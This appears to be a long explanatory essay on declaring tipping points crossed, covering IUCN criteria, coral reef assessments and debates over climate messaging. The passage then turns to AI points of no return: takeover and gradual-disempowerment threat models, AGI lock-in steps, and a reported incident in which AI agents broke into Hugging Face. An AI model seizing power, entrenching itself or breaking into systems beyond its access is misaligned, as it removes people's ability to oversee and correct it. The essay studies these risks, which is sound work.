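Wrongly giving up a species as extinct can contribute to its extinction. In 1998 the ornithologist Nigel Collar called this the Romeo error, after Shakespeare's Romeo, who kills himself because he wrongly believes Juliet is dead. People had long assumed that the Cebu flowerpecker, a small Philippine bird, had died out with its island's forests. When observers found it again in 1992, very little forest remained to protect. A reef could be lost in the same way if a government stopped controlling fishing there because someone had declared the reef past saving.

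IUCN added an intermediate label, "Critically Endangered (Possibly Extinct)", for species that have probably died out but that researchers haven't searched for thoroughly enough to declare them extinct. This lets scientists report their suspicion while conservationists keep looking. Climate scientists have no agreed equivalent, which may be why so many of them say we "may have crossed" a tipping point.

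### When has an ecosystem collapsed?

IUCN also keeps a Red List of Ecosystems. Its most severe category is Collapsed, which applies when it is virtually certain that an ecosystem has lost its defining features everywhere it occurred and no longer sustains its characteristic wildlife. Keith and colleagues set out the scientific basis for the list in 2013 and gave as an example the Aral Sea, which had lost most of its water to irrigation. The rules don't require the loss to be permanent, so "Collapsed" corresponds to the last of the five meanings of "crossed", that the new state has arrived.

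Assessors first describe the ecosystem and state what its collapse would look like. They then apply five criteria:

- A: how much of its area the ecosystem has lost
- B: how small its remaining area is
- C: how far its physical environment has deteriorated
- D: how far the interactions among its species have broken down
- E: how likely it is to collapse, according to a model

The overall rating is the worst that any of the criteria gives. For criteria C and D, assessors calculate how far the ecosystem has moved towards collapse:

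relative severity = (starting value − present value) / (starting value − collapse value)

Suppose that coral once covered 40 percent of a region's reefs and now covers 20 percent, and that assessors regard a reef with 5 percent cover as collapsed. The reefs have lost 20 of the 35 percentage points between their original cover and collapse, so the severity is 57 percent. If this decline took place within the past 50 years and affected at least 80 percent of the reef area, the reefs count as Endangered. If the assessors had put collapse at 15 percent cover, the loss would be 20 of 25 points, or 80 percent, and the same reefs would be Critically Endangered. The choice of threshold matters as much here as it does for the temperature at which reefs tip, but here the assessors have to state it, so a critic can try another number and see what changes.

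David Obura and colleagues applied these rules to the reefs of the Western Indian Ocean in *Vulnerability to collapse of coral reef ecosystems in the Western Indian Ocean* (2022). The study covered about 12,000 square kilometres of reef, roughly 5 percent of the world's total. They looked at changes in reef area, at corals, seaweed and two groups of fish, and at projected warming. They rated the region as a whole Vulnerable, the lowest of the three threatened categories. Ratings for its 11 subregions ranged from Vulnerable to Critically Endangered, and none had collapsed. Projected warming drove the worst ratings, which were around the islands, while fishing was the main problem along the mainland coast and in the northern Seychelles.

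The global survey later found 43 percent more coral in this region than in the survey's reference period. Both results can be correct, because a Red List rating also considers fish and future heat. But they show how much an assessment of reefs depends on what the assessors choose to measure. A rating of "Vulnerable" is also more informative for a government than "crossing", because it comes with a list of causes and the place where each one is worst.

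The ecosystem rules would need changes before anyone could use them for tipping points. Most of their time windows are 50 years, which suits reefs but not ice. In Joughin's simulations, Thwaites Glacier adds little to sea level for the first century of its collapse, so an assessor who looked only at ice lost so far would find nothing alarming. Criterion E is more promising because it lists an ecosystem as Critically Endangered if models give at least a 50 percent chance of collapse within 50 years. A similar rule with a window of several centuries and a stated level of warming could classify a glacier as committed to collapse without declaring it lost.

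The table compares the procedures. "None" means that no written rule for declaring a crossing appears to exist.

| Procedure | Variable | Threshold | Observation period | Who decides | How it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Exeter report | Global warming, with evidence of damage | Estimated range for each system, but no rule for "crossed" | None | Authors and editors | New edition |
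| UN Scientific Advisory Board brief | None | None | None | The Board, after consulting experts | New brief |
| IPCC assessment | Chosen by the authors | None, but calibrated terms for certainty | Chosen by the authors | Authors; governments approve the summary | Correction of errors, or the next assessment |
| WCRP assessment (in preparation) | Traits of tipping systems | None | None | Authors, then journal reviewers | Later research |
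| Red List of Ecosystems, "Collapsed" | Area and defining features | Features lost everywhere, with virtual certainty | None for collapse itself; often 50 years for measuring decline | Assessors and reviewers under IUCN rules | Reassessment |
| Red List of species, "Extinct" | Surviving individuals | None left, beyond reasonable doubt | Long enough to suit the species' life cycle | Assessors and reviewers under IUCN rules | Reassessment, for example after a rediscovery |

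## Does talk of tipping points help or mislead?

Talk of tipping points seems to make people only slightly more worried about climate change, if at all, and it can mislead them about what they can still save. Many people take "tipping point" to mean "point of no return". This interpretation does limited harm when scientists warn of a future threshold, but more when they announce that a system has crossed one, as the Exeter researchers did for coral reefs. Most experiments have tested warnings about future thresholds, so the dispute over the coral declaration rests largely on argument rather than experimental evidence.

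### The case against the term

The most detailed critique, *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues, 2025), came out ten months before the declaration. Kopp and colleagues agree that an AMOC shutdown or the loss of an ice sheet would be grave, but they object to putting such different events under one label.

Malcolm Gladwell's *The Tipping Point* (2000) popularised the phrase for changes that are both sudden and self-sustaining. The loss of an ice sheet sustains itself but isn't sudden on a human timescale, and the loss of Arctic summer sea ice seems to be neither self-amplifying nor irreversible. Researchers have since applied the term to migration, electric cars and food waste. Kopp and his co-authors doubt that a framework covering subjects as different as food waste and the AMOC can offer much insight.

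People also disagree about which social tipping points are good. In December 2023 the head of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, warned that pressure against fossil fuels "may reach a tipping point with irreversible consequences", an outcome many climate campaigners would have welcomed.

Some researchers who work on tipping points share these worries. Manjana Milkoreit, who co-led the governance section of the Exeter report, published a paper in 2023 on social tipping points, subtitled "Patterns and risks of overuse". Börner, a physicist at Utrecht University, writes that tipping points "have become a buzzword" and that poor definitions are causing confusion (2026). He proposes a better definition, whereas Kopp's group would mostly use other words.

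Kopp's group also cites a 2020 paper by Hillebrand and colleagues, *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data*. Thresholds could exist without showing up in data, for instance if measurements are noisy or if every ecosystem tips at a different level. The finding is therefore a better argument against announcing a single threshold for many ecosystems than against the idea that an ecosystem can tip.

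Another objection is that some systems may have no fixed threshold. In at least one climate model, the AMOC sometimes collapses and sometimes doesn't under identical greenhouse gas emissions. Kopp and colleagues argue that in such cases no level of warming can count as the tipping point. This variation is a good reason not to print a single temperature in a headline, but it doesn't show that there is no threshold. Even in the two-state model, which has a definite threshold, random disturbances can tip one of two identical systems and not the other.

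The critics' argument about motivation matters most for public debate. Research in social psychology suggests that people act in advance against threats that seem fairly certain and local, but climate tipping points are uncertain, global and hard to recognise as they happen. In democracies, policy is more likely to change after a visible crisis. New York City, for example, spent heavily on climate adaptation after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Kopp told Grist that nobody will ever stand up and say, "Today is the day the West Antarctic ice sheet is collapsing." He thinks warnings about tipping points made more sense 20 years ago, when the damage from climate change was less obvious. Now he would rather direct people's attention to the floods, fires and heatwaves that are evidence of it.

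Finally, the critics worry that people confuse tipping points with political targets. The 1.5°C limit in the Paris Agreement is a policy benchmark, yet journalists and even some researchers write of "the 1.5°C tipping point", and participants in the 2017 UN climate negotiations showed the same confusion in interviews and surveys. Scientists don't know tipping points that precisely. If they knew that several systems would collapse at exactly 1.50°C of warming, governments might go to extraordinary lengths to stop at 1.49°C, perhaps even spraying particles into the stratosphere to block sunlight. Kopp fears that if the world passes 1.5°C and nothing dramatic happens, people will trust scientists less. Others may conclude that it is too late to do anything.

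The paper presents several of these claims as hypotheses, including that talk of tipping points promotes fear and "doomism" and that passing 1.5°C will damage scientists' credibility. Scientific American reported that the critics think the concept can still be useful in public messages if scientists are clearer about definitions and uncertainties. The critics suggest the phrase "potential surprises" for dangers whose probability nobody knows.

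### Do abrupt changes need their own policies?

Tim Lenton told Grist by email that the critique misrepresented his and his colleagues' efforts to explain what they meant by tipping points, and that readers "could get the false impression that they don't exist". In his experience, the framing helps people understand the risks. He was also sad to see climate researchers picking arguments with each other when they face well-organised opposition. No reply seems to have appeared in a journal.

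Milkoreit, Willcock and their co-authors make a more substantial case in the governance chapter of the Exeter report. They argue that most climate policy treats warming as gradual and reversible, an approach that fails for tipping points in several ways. A collapse of the AMOC could cool northern Europe within decades, so a government that had planned only for warmer, wetter weather would have prepared for the wrong climate. Tipping in one system can help to trigger tipping in another. Wealthy northern countries that expect to escape the worst of climate change could also face new risks.

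The timing of emissions cuts matters more too. Two policies could both bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100, one after a brief overshoot and the other after a long one. Both would meet a target for 2100, but a glacier might survive only the brief overshoot. The Exeter chapter therefore recommends making the heaviest cuts in this decade and the next.

Kopp's group argues that advocates of special policies for tipping points should be able to say what a government would do if, and only if, it knew that a crossing was near. Coastal planners in some countries already allow for rapid ice loss without needing a special tipping-point policy. The critics say that for most other systems, the only options beyond faster emissions cuts are forms of geoengineering.

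The example of cooling in northern Europe shows that governments should plan for abrupt change, but not that they need the term "tipping point" to do so. A farm ministry that expected the cooling would choose different crops, and an energy ministry would plan for colder winters. Both could prepare equally well if the cooling were described as a "potential surprise".

The two groups also seem to draw opposite lessons from uncertainty. Kopp and his co-authors say that it makes tipping points a poor basis for targets, while the Exeter chapter argues that it strengthens the case for precaution. They can both be right. If a system were certain to tip at exactly 2°C, warming from 1.5 to 1.6°C would not tip it, and staying below 2°C would be enough. If the threshold is instead equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 3°C, each extra tenth of a degree in that range adds 5 percentage points to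 the chance of having passed it. No single temperature then stands out as a target, but every tenth of a degree is worth avoiding, as both groups recommend.

A few researchers prefer to avoid the argument about labels. Climate Matters' *Is Climate Overshoot the New Tipping Points?* points out that scientists can estimate the lasting effects of an overshoot on anything people care about without first deciding whether it counts as a tipping element. According to the blog, however, "overshoot" is unlikely to replace "tipping points", which is too deeply embedded in how people talk about the climate.

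### What people hear

The UK's Met Office studied how its own staff understand the term "tipping point". Macneill, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *An Up-HILL Battle*, ran four focus groups with 29 volunteers, including climate scientists, engineers and administrators. When participants wrote down what the term meant to them, the most common answers were "point of no return" (12 people) and "irreversible" (11).

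That is close to the Cambridge Dictionary's definition of a tipping point as the time at which a change "cannot be stopped", and stronger than the IPCC's, under which a change is only "often" abrupt or irreversible. The dictionary definition may have influenced the answers, because participants had already seen both definitions in an exercise that asked eight small groups to match dictionary definitions with scientific ones. The exercise left out the term itself, and only four groups matched the two definitions of "tipping point".

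Twenty-nine volunteers at a weather service don't represent the public. Still, if people who work alongside climate scientists take "tipping point" to mean "point of no return", newspaper readers probably do too. The emotional reactions are harder to interpret. When asked to choose a picture that fitted "tipping point", 25 of the 29 chose one with a negative tone or explained their choice in negative terms. But the researchers had found the pictures with search terms that included "crisis" and "extreme weather", so gloomy pictures were readily available.

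Many people know little about climate tipping points. Nadeau, Milkoreit and colleagues (2024), in *Missing the (tipping) point*, surveyed Norwegians online and found that only 13 percent could name an example or a characteristic of one. A 2023 survey of the British public by Bellamy, which Kopp's group cites, found that people were less aware of tipping points than of climate change in general, and more doubtful that society could respond to them effectively. This fits the critics' argument, but the survey doesn't show that hearing about tipping points caused the doubt. People might reasonably think that a collapsing ice sheet is harder to stop than warming in general.

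### Do warnings change what people think or do?

Researchers have to assign messages at random to find out whether the messages themselves have an effect. A 2020 online experiment, cited by both sides of the debate, did this with 398 people. One group read that continued emissions would change the climate steadily, and watched an animated graph of temperature rising in a straight line. Another read that the climate would change abruptly once warming passed certain thresholds, and watched a curve that grew steeper. A third group read only general facts about climate change, and a fourth read nothing.

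People who read about thresholds came to think that abrupt changes were more likely. But they were no more worried about climate change than those who read about steady warming, and they didn't consider its consequences more catastrophic or less controllable. Both groups were willing to give more money to environmental organisations than people who had read nothing, so reading about future warming apparently helped, whether or not the text mentioned tipping points.

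An experiment of this size could easily miss a small effect. With about 100 people in each group, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of roughly 0.28 standard deviations. The result makes a large effect unlikely, but a modest one in either direction is still possible.

The Norwegian survey also included an experiment comparing information about tipping points with general information about climate change. Nadeau and colleagues found that the tipping-point version had a somewhat stronger effect on how people saw the risk, though both effects were very small. Macneill and colleagues cite this study, among others, when they write that there is "no evidence" that communicating tipping points increases people's perception of climate risk. That is slightly too strong, since concern did increase in the Norwegian study. But the benefit looks small, and nobody has shown that it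 lasts.

More vivid presentations may have more effect. Nadeau and colleagues describe a 2006 study in which people were more concerned, and more willing to act, after watching *The Day After Tomorrow*, a disaster film in which a change in the Atlantic's currents suddenly freezes the Northern Hemisphere. But a big-budget film is hard to compare with a paragraph of text, and the film's science was mostly fiction. In a later study, scientists and campaigners involved in climate negotiations played a game about tipping points. Their questionnaire scores did not change significantly, possibly because they were already very worried, but their comments suggested greater concern.

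These results disappoint the scientists who adopted the term to create urgency. They are equally awkward for critics who expect it to cause despair.

### A warning and a verdict are different messages

Participants in the 2020 experiment read about what would happen if emissions continued, so they could still hope to prevent it. A message that a system has already crossed its tipping point removes that hope, at least for anyone who takes "tipping point" to mean "point of no return". No published experiment seems to have compared the two messages directly, so we can't infer from the small effects of warnings how people respond when told that a tipping point has been crossed.

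Talk of tipping points may discourage action, because further effort looks pointless if a single threshold has passed and nothing can undo it. That conclusion would be wrong for reefs if they have many thresholds. In the earlier illustration with widely spread thresholds, half of all reefs would have tipped at 1.5°C and 75 percent at 1.7°C. Stopping warming at 1.5°C rather than 1.7°C would save a quarter of the world's reefs, even though "reefs" could have been declared past their tipping point years before.

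Saying that a threshold has been crossed can mislead even for a system with only one threshold. *Climate tipping is not instantaneous* (Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox, 2025) stresses that a system need not tip if the overshoot is short enough. For a slow system such as an ice sheet, having crossed the threshold can therefore be a reason to get back below it quickly.

In the Exeter report, Milkoreit and Willcock's governance scheme reserves prevention for systems that haven't yet tipped. A minister who read that chapter alongside the announcement that reefs "are crossing" their tipping point could conclude that it was time to stop trying to save them, but the report's coral specialists want those efforts to continue.

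### How reef conservationists took the declaration

Within three weeks of the declaration, two conservationists objected to how people were talking about it. In *Vive la resilient*, Darling and Wright (2025) accepted that the heat had killed large amounts of coral, but warned that calling the collapse inevitable "risks something dangerous: resignation". They cited reefs in Fiji that had lost more than half of their hard coral and were back near their earlier level within four years, and reefs in the Seychelles that recovered faster from the 2016 heatwave than from the 1998 one.

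Emily Darling directs coral conservation at the Wildlife Conservation Society, and Melissa Wright leads the ocean programme at Bloomberg Philanthropies, which supports the society's work on heat-resistant reefs. They know the subject well, but they have a stake in donors believing that reefs can survive. They mainly object to talk of an "inevitable point of no return", which appeared in some headlines but not in the Exeter researchers' own claim.

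Vogt-Vincent and his co-authors, who raised the scientific objection that reefs may yet adapt and recover, give a similar warning in the abstract of their 2026 paper. They write that overstating confidence in the future of reefs "damages trust in scientists" and makes conservation less likely. Both effects are plausible, but the experiments described above don't test either. Scientists could also do damage by promising a recovery that never came.

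Other researchers accept the Exeter claim but worry about its effects. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Protecting coral reefs with hopeful visions* states that reefs "are passing a climate tipping point" and that this may lead governments and funders to believe it is too late to save them. It introduces *Reimagining coral reef futures*, in which Gianelli, Pereira and colleagues, including Darling, argue that bleak stories about reefs can become self-reinforcing because they leave people feeling helpless.

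The team invented three hopeful stories to counter this. One is set in the 22nd century, after reefs have tipped and many islanders have fled. As the ocean cools, their descendants return and restock the reefs with larvae from places where coral survived. The story shows that someone can believe reefs will tip and still see a reason to protect the surviving coral. Participants said the exercise gave them hope, but they were mostly reef experts who had chosen to take part, so their reaction is weak evidence of how donors or ministers would respond.

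In their published questions and answers, the Exeter coral researchers, McField and colleagues, asked themselves whether conservation should now stop. They replied, "we're not saying we're at the end of the road", and called local protection "more essential than ever". They want more money to reduce overfishing, sewage and fertiliser runoff. They also want larger areas closed to fishing, and help for people whose reefs no longer feed them or protect their coasts.

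Their reply is consistent with the science, since reefs under less local pressure can withstand more heat. It is also very close to what Darling and Wright recommend. But a question-and-answer document reaches far fewer people than a headline, and this one was needed to correct an impression that the announcement had helped create.

Some of the first announcements were better than others at showing that the outcome was still open. Grist reported that Earth had "already reached its first major tipping point", meaning the mass death of tropical corals. ZSL, the London zoological society where Pearce-Kelly works, was clearer, writing that reefs were passing their tipping point and would be lost "unless global warming is reversed", and that small refuges might survive and needed protection. Lenton, quoted in Oceanographic, began by describing reefs as "vanishing" but also said they would almost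 completely collapse unless the heating is reversed.

There seems to be no evidence so far that the declaration changed funding or policy in either direction. The critics don't cite a donor who withdrew, and the Exeter researchers don't cite one who gave more. Darling and Wright mention 11 countries that promised to protect climate-resilient reefs, but those promises came in June 2025, four months before the declaration. They also report that IUCN members agreed at their congress to seek more money and stronger cooperation for reefs, though the bleaching alone could explain that decision. Any effect on budgets would be hard to isolate, because the declaration came out during the worst bleaching on record and just before a UN climate summit, both of which gave governments other reasons to think about reefs.

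## What would an AI point of no return be?

An AI point of no return would be the moment after which people can no longer prevent or undo their disempowerment by AI. Disempowerment means losing effective influence over the systems that determine their future. As with an ice sheet committed to collapse, the moment could pass long before anyone saw the loss. AI systems might seize power, or people might gradually hand it over because machines do more and more jobs better and more cheaply than people can.

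### A deadline for action

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, defined the point of no return in a 2020 post on the web forum LessWrong, *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, as "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk".

Kokotajlo gave three examples of situations where he thinks it may already be too late, even though no AI governs anyone yet. In one, a developer still has its superhuman AI confined, but nobody knows how to make such a system safe, and rivals are about to build and release their own. In another, weaker AI has spread through the economy and makes so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In the third, AI persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that governments can't take the danger seriously. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who similarly argues that because the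 effects of climate change are so delayed, people should focus on the time when they can still act.

The deadline for acting depends on how long the response takes. If AI would escape human control at time T, and a response needs time L to take effect, people have to start it by T − L. Suppose, for illustration, that control would fail in January 2030. Work on a law that takes three years to pass and enforce would have to start by January 2027, and work on a treaty that takes five years would have had to start by January 2025. An emergency shutdown of data centres that takes a month could start as late as December 2029. The point of no return is the latest of these deadlines, counting only responses that would work. As with a glacier, its date depends on both the danger and what people can do.

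It also depends on who "people" are. In Kokotajlo's second example, society could still slow AI down but chooses not to. Those who worry about AI have lost their influence, so the example meets his definition, but humanity as a whole can still act. Kokotajlo adds that influence might fade over several years, and that the fading may already have begun. If the loss is gradual, there might be no single date for it, as with the world's reefs.

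### Why not watch the economy?

Around 2020, forecasters often used economic growth to mark the arrival of powerful AI. Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, objected that growth and the point of no return are separate effects of AI progress. They may require different AI abilities and take different amounts of time to follow once those abilities exist, so the economy could look normal when the point of no return passes.

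For example, an AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace many workers, but a political faction might pay that much for its advice. New products also need factories and customers, which can take years, while a political or military takeover might be faster. An AI hostile to human interests might even get its way without a takeover, just by persuading officials that existing safeguards were good enough.

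Kokotajlo offers European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth picked up only around 1850. He thinks that by 1700 non-Western peoples could do little to stop European dominance. The example shows that power can shift long before growth speeds up. It is weaker evidence for a point of no return, because most colonies later became independent, though the effects of colonial rule lasted. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on such analogies.

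One objection is that AI has many more ways to be useful than to cause a catastrophe, so economic growth should speed up first. Kokotajlo replies that faster growth might require automating something like 30 percent of human tasks, and that by then AI could probably do at least one of the things that lead to a point of no return. That is plausible, but the 30 percent is a guess, and he accepts that growth could speed up first. He considers the market value of leading AI projects a better indicator than economic output.

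### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control even if no AI tried to take it. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well today partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and judgement, which gives those in charge a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI did the work, that reason would weaken.

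A firm that replaces staff with AI can expand quickly, because software is easy to copy and can run around the clock. Its rivals have to follow or lose business. US workers have received about 60 percent of the country's economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of that output. If wages disappeared, most households would have less to spend, and firms would have less reason to make what those households want. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so the early years could look like a success.

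Harmful ideas in a culture have so far been limited by their dependence on people, since an ideology that destroyed its followers also lost the people who spread it. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat material could keep such an ideology going without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues point to "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, their accounts ended up in training data, and other companies' models could then imitate it after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the personality spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

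Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens, so they can ignore them more easily. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might do the same. If machines also replaced police and soldiers, there would be nobody in the security forces to refuse an order to crush a protest.

These changes could reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising for more automation. Attempts to help may also backfire. For example, state support for people who have lost their wages makes them dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

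Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but have little say. In "absolute disempowerment", they can't reliably get necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

### Which steps would sustain themselves?

The argument combines feedbacks with assumptions about technology, politics and human behaviour.

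| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost all work | Assumed |
| Firms and governments adopt AI because their rivals do | Could sustain itself, since each adoption puts more pressure on the rest |
| People and firms invest less in skills that AI may replace | Could sustain itself, since a less skilled workforce makes AI more attractive |
| Institutions serve people less once they need them less | Assumed, with some support from oil states |
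| Losing influence in one area weakens people in the others | Could sustain itself if the links are strong enough |
| People fail to stop the process, and the loss is permanent | Assumed |

How strong is "strong enough"? Suppose that each point of influence people lose over the economy costs them g points over the state, and each point lost over the state costs them h more points over the economy. As long as gh is below 1, an initial economic loss of d points grows to

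total loss = d / (1 − gh)

With g and h both at 0.5, an initial loss of 10 points grows to about 13 and stops. With both at 0.9, it grows to about 53. If gh reaches 1, the loss continues until no influence is left. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured g or h.

Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that both are above zero, but these don't show that their product reaches 1. Some real feedbacks don't run away, such as the one in Arctic summer sea ice. Kulveit and colleagues list the tipping points of these social systems among the open research questions.

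### Would ownership, law or competition protect people?

People can influence an economy without working in it. Shareholders don't run the companies they own, but managers still have to serve them. If people owned the AI companies, or governments taxed the profits and shared them out, people would still have money to spend and firms would still compete for it.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could keep people prosperous but are not convinced that it would keep them in charge. For example, people might start out directing 99 percent of the world's wealth and AI systems 1 percent. If the wealth people direct grows by 5 percent a year and the wealth AI systems direct grows by 15 percent, AI systems will direct about half of the total after 50 years, even though people will be more than 11 times richer than at the start. The calculation assumes that AI systems reinvest their gains and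 that the legal owners have no real control over the money. If the owners could still redirect it, people would not have lost control.

Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who started in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. This suggests that owners of old wealth can fall behind, though the aristocrats lost dominance without becoming helpless. A bigger weakness of relying on ownership is that most people own little capital, so a wealthy minority could keep its influence while everyone else lost theirs along with their wages.

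Laws could help by requiring human oversight of important decisions or barring AI systems from owning property. Kulveit and colleagues recommend such measures but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. Companies are more tempted to evade a rule the more it reduces their profits, and a country that enforces it may fall behind one that doesn't. Their pessimism therefore depends on governments failing to agree on common rules, since an agreement among the main powers would stop competition between them from pushing each to hand more control to AI.

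### What if AI does what its users want?

Researchers call an AI aligned if it does what its developers or users intend. If everyone had an aligned AI, it seems that people could ask their AI to help them keep their influence, and it would do so.

Kulveit and colleagues think aligned AI would not be enough, because following each user's instructions can still produce a result that nobody wants. For example, a manager might ask an AI whether to automate her staff's jobs. If her competitors are about to do the same, the honest answer may be yes. When she and her competitors all follow this advice, thousands of people lose their jobs, even though each AI has served its user well.

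So alignment doesn't guarantee a good outcome, but aligned AI can still be useful. The manager's staff could use AI too, to organise a union or campaign for a new law. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates to represent people's interests, and better tools for forecasting and collective bargaining. Much would depend on whether ordinary people had access to AI as capable as that of large companies and governments.

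### Wouldn't people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment portray people as too passive. He examines Kulveit's paper and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI add up until society collapses. He says both include feedbacks that make the danger worse but none that hold it back. He argues that people who lose jobs or freedom will interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back.

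Jedlička cites the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's resistance includes hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data and strikes by screenwriters demanding rules on AI. He thinks the next protesters may be better placed to organise because many will be highly skilled professionals. He also expects outcomes to differ between countries. The European Union regulates AI more strictly and protects workers better than the United States does, while China's Communist Party can control how companies use AI. A worldwide loss of influence is therefore less likely than a mixture of outcomes, some of which may reverse.

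His criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss protest and regulation and explain why each might fail. The machine-breakers are also an awkward example, since Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of their revolts was often short-lived. But he is right that anyone forecasting permanent loss has to explain why resistance would fail everywhere. Timing also matters. A strike works only while employers need the strikers, so one that might succeed early on could fail ten years later. If so, the point of no return would be the moment when resistance could no longer succeed.

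Resistance might not preserve human influence. Jedlička imagines a conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people it has harmed. A government facing such a conflict might automate its police sooner. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society that people cause by expecting advanced AI. This break could come before the technology does.

### Could the loss be permanent?

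Kulveit and colleagues call the loss "effectively irreversible", but unlike the researchers who simulated Thwaites Glacier, they don't say over what period or under what conditions recovery would fail. A specific claim would be, for instance, that people couldn't regain their influence within a century even if every government tried to restrict AI.

There are reasons to expect some hysteresis, meaning that undoing the loss would take more than removing its cause. If a country banned AI from its hospitals after 30 years of use, it might have few experienced doctors left. But it could train new ones, so recovery would be slow but possible.

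Other researchers have made a stronger case for permanence. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, consider what would become possible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Governments and ideologies have so far changed partly because leaders die, successors disagree with them and subordinates disobey. An institution staffed by AGI could avoid all of this in four steps:

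1. It stores a detailed record of its goals, with error correction and copies in many places.
2. It builds AI systems that pursue those goals.
3. When a hard case comes up, it consults a freshly restored copy of the original AI, whose goals have had no time to drift.
4. It watches for rivals and stops them from building weapons or a competing power.

Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself. They present this as feasible, not as a forecast. It also requires people to solve the alignment problem. They warn that if people keep building more capable AI without solving it, the result could be permanent disempowerment by a different route.

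The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, that lasting control could begin with a short period in power. A world government that was secure for 10 years could use that time to secure its power for the next 20, then use those 20 years to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The government's chance of lasting depends on how quickly its risk of losing power declines. If the risk is 10 percent in every term, the government has a 35 percent chance of surviving ten terms and will almost certainly lose power eventually. If the risk starts at 10 percent and halves with each term, the chance that it never loses power is about 81 percent.

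For this reason, MacAskill thinks the point of no return could come well before the technology for permanent control exists. He also says that rulers in a locked-in society might be able to change it but never choose to. Their rule would then be irreversible only "practically", the word Boers used about Greenland's ice loss.

These arguments don't fit gradual disempowerment perfectly. A lock-in could leave a human dictator in charge, and most people would then have lost their influence to another person. *AGI and Lock-in* mainly concerns a single dominant institution that wants to stay as it is, while Kulveit and colleagues describe many competing companies and states that nobody fully controls. Such a world might keep changing, though MacAskill suggests that it could still settle into a lasting balance of power if defence became much easier than attack. Even if it didn't settle, further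 change wouldn't necessarily return power to people. The case for permanence is therefore stronger for a deliberate seizure of power than for a gradual drift.

### How much time do people say is left?

The computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton gave one of the shortest estimates of how long lawmakers had to act: "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." NBC News reported on 17 September 2026 that he said this in answer to a question at a closed-door briefing in the Capitol. Senator Bernie Sanders had arranged a private Senate briefing on the dangers of AI for 16 September, with Hinton among the speakers, according to Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

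NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), which relays the exchange, also quotes Hinton's remarks to reporters afterwards. He said that AI was now designing better AI and would "get out of control unless we do something". He called a recent incident, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the platform Hugging Face, a "little Chernobyl".

Hinton's year is a deadline for lawmakers. He said many researchers now expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in "only a few years". Both estimates could be right if, for example, superintelligence were three years away and effective rules took two years to pass and enforce, leaving lawmakers one year to start. This is only one possible reading, since the quoted remarks don't include a calculation or specify which safeguards would come too late. His "unless" means he thinks people can still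 prevent the loss of control.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, gave a longer timetable in 2024. He estimated a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AGI and die out as a result. He placed most of that risk between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. On his account, people could therefore live for years after losing control.

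Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that it was still possible to intervene, though they knew of no concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. In August 2025 MacAskill thought it likely that someone could already begin the kind of self-extending hold on power he describes. If so, the danger has begun, but it doesn't follow that anyone has used the opportunity or that the point of no return has passed.

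## How could anyone declare that an AI point of no return had passed?

Nobody could back up a declaration today that an AI point of no return had passed. A government could show that it had lost one power, such as the power to take an AI model out of service, by trying to use that power and failing. To declare a general point of no return, someone would also have to show that no other power would work and that the loss would last. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own work when they chose to. That is the best evidence so far against such a declaration, but it covers only a small part of the question.

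### The five meanings of "crossed", applied to AI

| Meaning for the climate | Equivalent for AI | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Warming exceeds the central estimate of the threshold | AI capability, or dependence on AI, exceeds the level at which experts expect disempowerment | An agreed measure and an estimated threshold |
| Warming exceeds the whole threshold range | It exceeds even the highest estimate | The same, with a credible upper limit |
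| Self-sustaining change has begun | People would keep losing influence even if AI stopped improving | A long halt in AI progress, or a tested model of one |
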